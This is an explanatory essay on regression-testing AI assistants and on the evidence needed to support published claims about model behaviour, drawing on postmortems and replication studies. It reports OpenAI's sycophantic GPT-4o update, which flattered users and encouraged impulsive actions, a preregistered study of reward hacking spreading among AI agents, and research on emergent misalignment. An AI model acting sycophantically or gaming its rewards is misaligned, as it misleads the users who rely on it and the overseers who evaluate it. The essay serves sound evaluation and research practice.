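New models can also get worse at one thing while improving at another. Abbassi and colleagues compared models on two sets of programming tasks, generating ten programs per task with each model. GPT-4o's share of incorrect programs was 4 percentage points lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's on 164 short algorithmic tasks, but 12 points higher on 1,140 practical ones. On the practical tasks, the share of programs with missing imports or declarations, such as a line that loads a library, was 52 points higher. The researchers suggest that GPT models struggle with external libraries. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote programs as if the necessary lines were already in place, in which case a short instruction might fix the problem.

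Sorting cases into useful slices by hand takes time. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, automated this for AI agents that repair software, using 500 bug reports from 12 projects. From the logs of the old version's runs, they calculated ten measures for each bug, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing. A search algorithm then formed slices of 5 to 19 bugs with similar measures and, as far as possible, the same outcome. They applied the method to two changes of model and two changes of prompt:

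| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Some slices got worse even when the overall score rose by nearly 25 points. But one additional failure made a slice count as worse, and the way the slices were formed makes this likely to happen by chance. If the old version fixed every bug in a slice, the slice's score can only stay the same or fall. If it fixed all ten bugs in a slice, and the agent fixes each bug 98% of the time, the slice would get worse in about 18% of comparisons even if the agent hadn't changed. Comparing the old version with itself would show how many of the 13 slices in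 the first row to expect by chance.

Muse and colleagues also tried to find the affected slices with fewer runs. They ran only one to four bugs from each slice on the new version, then ranked the slices by how likely they were to have got worse. This ranking beat a random order by 8% to 34% with one bug per slice, and by 37% to 46% with four, on a measure of how early the affected slices appear. Testing four bugs from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs instead of 500. The gains may be somewhat exaggerated, because for each change they reported the best of 12 variants of the method.

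### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in testing, then withdrew it within days. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

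OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing did not prevent the update's release. Tests on stored questions, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

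The trial with users was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in training, and it used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

A fixed test case for sycophancy could store a conversation in which a user presents a reckless investment plan and asks for encouragement. The reply would pass only if it named the main risk. The suite would also need sound plans, so that a model that criticised every plan would fail. OpenAI has said that it is adding sycophancy tests to its release process and will block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good.

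### Faults outside the model

Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third sometimes excluded the most probable token from selection.

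The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. After a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, this rose to 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a suite of 200 requests would contain only one or two misrouted requests, and even if both failed, the result would be within normal variation. At 16%, about 32 would be misrouted, but only if the tests went through the same routing as customers' requests.

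Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the systems customers use.

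Anthropic had another such failure in spring 2026, with its programming tool Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning, a trade-off that looked acceptable in testing but that users disliked. The other two were a bug in how the tool handled old conversations and a new line in the system prompt.

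The line, a longer version of the shop's "be brief", limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Small declines like this are hard to detect. If a suite's pass rate falls from 80% to 77%, an unpaired comparison needs about 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

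Replaying saved conversations can miss faults in the software around the model. In one case, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to save computation. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things. A test case that supplies the complete conversation directly to the model would bypass the faulty code. To catch the fault, a test would have to leave a session idle for more than an hour, or simulate this, and then continue it for several turns.

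Anthropic says users' reports, especially specific and reproducible examples, allowed it to identify the problems. One outside investigation was much larger than most test suites. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls.

### Finding the change responsible

A failing fixture shows the shop that behaviour has changed, but not why. If a release contains three changes, the shop can revert one at a time and run the suite, restoring each change before trying the next. As with prompt edits, the results can mislead when two changes interact or when either alone is enough to cause the failure. Adding each change separately to the old version helps to tell these cases apart.

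OpenAI had tested several changes in its update that each looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that they may have interacted to produce the sycophancy.

When there are many changes, repeatedly halving the list is a quicker way to find the one responsible. For 16 changes made in sequence, the shop first tests the version after the eighth. If the failure is already there, one of the first eight changes caused it; otherwise, one of the last eight did. Halving the remaining changes each time identifies a single change in four tests. Each test has to be reliable, because one wrong result makes the search continue in the wrong half. If each test has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 66%.

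A search may correctly identify the change that triggered a problem but miss the underlying fault. When Anthropic rewrote the code that selects tokens, for example, it removed a workaround that had been hiding a fault in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. Reverting the rewrite would restore the old behaviour but leave the fault in place. The fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went with unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on.

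If the provider changed the model, the shop has no change of its own to revert. It can still run its fixed test cases on a schedule and, if the provider offers a version that doesn't change, run them on both that version and the current one. If results get worse on both versions at the same time, the cause is more likely to be the shop's own software or the provider's servers than the new model.

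### Old fixtures and fitted prompts

Fixed test cases go out of date. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days, correct replies will start to fail. The shop then has to update the expected answers, and someone who accepts all the new replies at once may approve mistakes. Customers' questions change too. A suite written before the shop introduced store credit can't show how the assistant handles questions about it.

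Prompts can also become fitted to the fixtures. Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a prompt on 150 fixtures, and the assistant has a 90% chance of passing each fixture with every version. The best version will typically score between 94% and 95% by luck alone. The engineer may also add instructions that fix particular fixtures, such as a reminder about jackets, without improving the replies to other customers.

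To detect this, the shop can set aside another 50 fixtures and never use them when working on the prompt. If the score on the original 150 rises from 90% to 97% while the score on the held-out fixtures stays near 90%, much of the gain is probably luck or fitting. With only 50 fixtures, the held-out score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the shop should run them several times and add more when it can. It also has to replace them from time to time, because each time an engineer reads the held-out failures and changes the prompt in response, the prompt becomes partly fitted to those fixtures.

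A prompt can also become fitted to a particular model. In the study by Ma, Yang and Kästner, the prompt with a detailed description of toxicity did best of the four on the online comments for each of the first four models. On the newest model it scored 73.3%, while the prompt with examples scored 82.0%. When the shop changes models, it should therefore retest its earlier prompts along with the current one.

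## How much evidence should a published claim carry?

The shop can act on its own tests without convincing anyone else. But suppose one of its engineers publishes the results under the title "AI assistants hide refund deadlines from customers". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests that readers ask what exactly a claim asserts, what was tested, and whether the two match. Here they don't match, because the title is about assistants in general and implies an intention, while the shop counted omissions by one assistant on 100 messages. The engineer could collect much more evidence or choose a more modest title, such as "Our assistant left out the refund deadline in 31 of 100 replies".

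### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues sort evidence into three levels by the claims it supports. Behavioural evidence shows how often a defined behaviour occurs in a given setting, under a given scoring method. Functional evidence shows what the behaviour leads to. The effect has to appear where people might plausibly use the model and persist across different users and wordings. If the claimed harm is to people, a judge model's assessment usually isn't enough. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. The cause may be inside the network, or it may be a line in the prompt, a training signal or the surrounding software. Researchers have to change the suspected cause, observe the result and test other explanations.

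The shop's 31 omissions are behavioural evidence. To get functional evidence, it could add the missing deadline to a random half of the replies that lack it, then compare how many customers in each half return their goods too late. The control line, "It's Tuesday", provides causal evidence, because omissions rose even though the line has nothing to do with brevity. The shop therefore knows something about the cause without knowing whether any customer lost money. This is why Gupta and colleagues don't expect every study to go through the levels in order; a study needs the level that its claim requires.

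Gupta and colleagues also suggest which decisions each level of evidence can support. Behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model, doing more research and disclosing the problem when the model is released. Functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting a model's use or regulating it, because it shows that the behaviour has consequences. Causal-mechanistic evidence suits safety arguments that have to hold in new conditions, where a measured rate may no longer apply. They call these pairings indicative, since the right threshold also depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger would do more harm.

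The levels help to separate several claims that share a name. Emergent misalignment covers at least three:

| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | After training on insecure code, a model gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a certain rate | Repeated runs on many varied questions, scored by a checked judge |
| Functional | People who use such a model for ordinary work come to harm | Realistic tasks with real users |
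| Causal-mechanistic | The harmful content of the training data causes the change, not its oddity | Copies of one model trained equally long on harmful, odd and ordinary data |

Published experiments establish that the behaviour occurs, but the rates they measured may not apply to other questions. Gupta and colleagues note that many of these studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. The claim that harmful training data causes the behaviour is weaker still when the measured rate is low, because training on harmless data can produce a low rate too. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found patterns in the weights that correlate strongly with harmful behaviour but did not alter those patterns to see whether the behaviour changed. This evidence gives a developer good reason to test a model again after any narrow training, but a rule against particular kinds of training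 data would need evidence that the data causes the behaviour.

### What others need to repeat a result

| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and the dates of the runs | Others test a different model with the same name |
| Full text of every prompt, including the system prompt | A small difference in wording changes the result |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits and rules for retries | Others get different answers, or count refusals that the first team retried |
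| Every run, including failed and excluded ones | Nobody can recalculate the rate or question the exclusions |
| Scoring code, or the judge's version and instructions | Others score the same replies differently |

Most of these items appear in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), written by 22 researchers. The paper separates what a study must report from what it should report. It also recommends including an open model as a baseline, so that other researchers can repeat at least that part of the study after a provider withdraws the commercial model. It cites a review of 72 papers on security and software engineering, which found at least one pitfall specific to language models in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls.

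*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce published studies of commercial LLMs. The team examined 85 articles from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided material too incomplete to use. Eight did not name the model, and only 29 gave the temperature. The team found 18 studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to have usable code, but could run only five. Two of the five reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce.

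The largest gap came from a study of translating computer programs between languages. It reported success on 79.9% of translations from Python, while 15 new runs gave a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. The original article named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess the version. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Without the missing details, it is impossible to tell whether the drop came from the model version, the rebuilt software or an error in the original study.

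Their counts also depend on how they defined success. A reported figure counted as reproduced if it fell within the 95% range of the new runs, a test that is lenient for noisy measures and harsh for stable ones. In a study of finding security flaws, one measure varied from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so almost any plausible figure would have passed. In a study of reading computer logs, a reported score of 0.857 failed because the new runs never fell below 0.862. It would be more useful to set in advance how large a difference would change the study's conclusion.

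An earlier replication, *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, June 2024), tested whether findings about five published prompting techniques carry over to other models and questions. It used six models and 750 hand-checked questions. Adding "Let's think step by step" had improved accuracy by an average of about 36% in the original study but made no difference on average in the replication. Repeating the question helped only the two Llama 3 models.

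These failures don't prove the original results false. Many models had begun to reason step by step without a prompt, although the instruction didn't help the older GPT-3.5 either. The tests of single models were also small, and one model's gain of 8.67 points on 150 questions was not statistically significant. Still, within two years it was wrong to treat the original results as facts about language models in general.

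### What closed models rule out

At least four of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues tried to run relied on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Michaelov and colleagues list withdrawal as one of three problems with closed models, which are hosted products whose weights and workings outsiders can't inspect. Another is that outsiders can't tell which part of the product produced a behaviour. For example, a hosted assistant might score highly on arithmetic partly because it passes sums to a calculator.

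The third problem is that a closed model usually returns only text. A doctor who uses one for a diagnosis would want to know how close the second most likely diagnosis was. The model can output a probability when prompted, but that number may not match the probabilities it computed. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers should use open-weight models where they can, and that reviewers may reject papers that ignore these problems.

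The strongest argument for studying closed models is that hundreds of millions of people use them. Someone who wants to know whether a shopping assistant misleads customers has to test that assistant, with its filters and hidden instructions. If the claim is about the product, it doesn't matter which component is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues accept this argument, and they also accept using closed models to produce solutions that others can check, such as proofs.

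One reply to the argument that closed models perform best is that claims about performance need evidence too. This reply is incomplete for safety research, because if a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, testing a weaker open model won't reveal it. A study that records the closed model's version and the dates, and also tests an open model, is better than no study.

Findings about the effects of training are hard to replicate even with open weights. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that training a frontier model costs so much that developers do it only once. Researchers therefore experiment on smaller models, or give a finished model extra training instead of repeating the full run. Each substitute adds an assumption. For example, extra training that repeats the same private data several times tends to exaggerate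 how much a model would leak after seeing the data once in its main training.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A repeatable result can still mislead if the researcher chose it from many others. The best of 20 prompt versions can score well by luck, and the worst of 20 harmless polite phrases can likewise seem to make the assistant forget deadlines. If published without the other 19 results, that one would look like a discovery.

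One of the studies that Vaugrante and colleagues re-examined reported a relative improvement of 115% from adding emotional lines such as "This is very important to my career" to prompts, but based the figure on the best of 11 lines. Averaged over all 11, the improvement on the same tasks was 4.42%.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, explains why this problem is worse with language models than with human participants. A psychologist has to recruit and pay people for every new version of an experiment, while a new version of a prompt takes seconds and costs pennies. The abandoned versions leave no trace in the published paper. Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.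 A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present each as confirming the others.

Some of that range probably reflects real differences between models and prompts, so the average of all 2,430 results isn't the true answer either. Readers need to see how the results vary and which factors they vary with.

Researchers have the same freedom when they use a model to label data. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels, treating the conclusions from human labels as correct. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the direction.

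An honest researcher who picked one reasonable combination and kept to it would also have been wrong about 31% of the time with the best models tested. Most of these errors were missed effects. Disclosing every combination exposes a deliberate search, but it doesn't correct labelling errors. Researchers need human labels for that. Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of around 10% when using just 100 human labels and no model labels.

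### Committing in advance

Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis, method and analysis before collecting the data. Psychologists adopted it after a 2015 project repeated published studies and got significant results in only 36% of the repetitions, compared with 97% of the originals. For experiments on models, researchers using Vaccaro's template record the exact model version, the settings, the full prompts, the judge's instructions, the rule for excluding responses and the main outcome. They also record how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Trying 15 prompts isn't misconduct, but readers should know if the researcher registered the one that gave the expected result.

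Preregistration is weak when the model already exists, because a dishonest researcher can run the whole experiment, register the version that worked and run it again. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose committing to run the experiment on the first suitable model released after registration, so that researchers can't tune their prompts on it beforehand.

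They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, were AI-written. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the later day should be chosen half the time. The researchers ran 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings and looked for false effects, such as choosing the later day at least 53% of the time. The next model failed to repeat the false effect in 73.9% of cases on the reviews and 72.7% on the diaries. In a test they had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

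The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Each percentage came from 100 pairs of days, and a model guessing at random would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. A result that reached 53% by chance would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the measured 72.7%. Testing the same model on new diaries might also have exposed most of these false effects. The advantage of using an unreleased model is that the researcher can't try it early. This method suits studies that use models as labelling tools, but a different result from a successor doesn't refute a claim about one named model.

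*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers a useful design for such claims. It reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether cheating spreads among AI agents. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, and predicted a range for each result. A predicted range is easier to get wrong than a predicted direction, so it is a stronger test.

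Vaid could still explore between experiments. An early one removed two features of the agents' shared record at once, and a later one removed them separately. A program flagged possible cheating. Language models then checked every flag and a random tenth of the unflagged submissions, without knowing which condition each submission came from. After finding that only 78% of the flags in the first experiment were correct, Vaid revised the program. The protocols include dated notes of any changes. Because Vaid planned the combined analysis after the experiments, he treats the separate preregistered tests as the confirmatory results. One weakness is that the protocols sit in the project's own repository until the article is published, whereas a public registry would let readers check the dates now.

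### Objections to strict standards

Gupta and colleagues take seriously the objection that demanding strong evidence can delay action on serious risks. Calls for more evidence held back the regulation of tobacco, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Risks from AI may be even easier to neglect because they have no precedent and are hard to measure. Gupta and colleagues reply that people should take precautions under uncertainty but still describe that uncertainty rigorously. Documentation, outside testing and incident reporting can begin before there is a settled explanation.

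A simple calculation supports the distinction. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. An extra review that costs $10,000 and would prevent a $10 million loss is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so weak evidence can easily justify it. But if researchers present a 1% risk of that loss as a 50% risk, precautions costing up to $5 million will seem justified, when anything above $100,000 is too much.

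The reply works less well for catastrophes. Functional evidence that a model causes a catastrophe would be available only once the catastrophe happened, so regulators may have to act on behavioural evidence and theory. The proposed levels allow for this only through the proviso about the relative harm of errors. In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter said that researchers face a related difficulty, because many safety plans depend on finding misbehaviour while models are still weak, which often requires contrived experiments. The commenter added that concrete demonstrations persuade people who ignore theoretical arguments, but that readers tend to forget what the contrived experiment was meant to measure.

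Others object that exploratory work shouldn't have to meet the standards of a final test, because researchers first need to find out which phenomena are worth testing that rigorously. Gupta and colleagues agree, provided the work is labelled "exploratory". In the discussion, one of the team praised the first study of emergent misalignment and said the larger problem was that later researchers inherited its limitations without questioning them. Citations and summaries therefore need to keep the label, though the original researchers have little control over them.

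Checklists can also lead researchers to do work for show. The developer who had defended leaving that study's judge uncalibrated complained that reviewers asked for human calibration without naming any fault it might reveal. Experience with artefact badges, which conferences award for sharing usable code, suggests this worry is justified. Angermeir and colleagues found that half of the articles with a badge for reusable material no longer met the badge's requirements about a year later.

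Another participant replied with a case where a routine check would have mattered. A later study trained models on risky financial advice, then tested them with a question about making a quick buck. The participant said this overlap nearly doubled the measured misalignment in some evaluations, and that for some models a single question accounted for most of the misaligned answers. A wider set of questions would have reduced both problems. The developer accepted the criticism but maintained that the study was useful and that skipping such checks is often reasonable. Reviewers could settle many of these disputes by saying which error a check would catch and whether that error would change the conclusion.

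The last objection is that words such as "deception" are useful shorthand. They help policymakers quickly understand the worry and help researchers decide what to look for. Gupta and colleagues would keep the words but require each study to define them. Without definitions, results that seem to concern one phenomenon may not be comparable. For example, two tests of "situational awareness" measure quite different things. In one, models do tasks on a Linux computer, while in the other they mostly answer questions. A definition in the methods section won't help people who read only the headline, so the title or abstract should also state what the model did.
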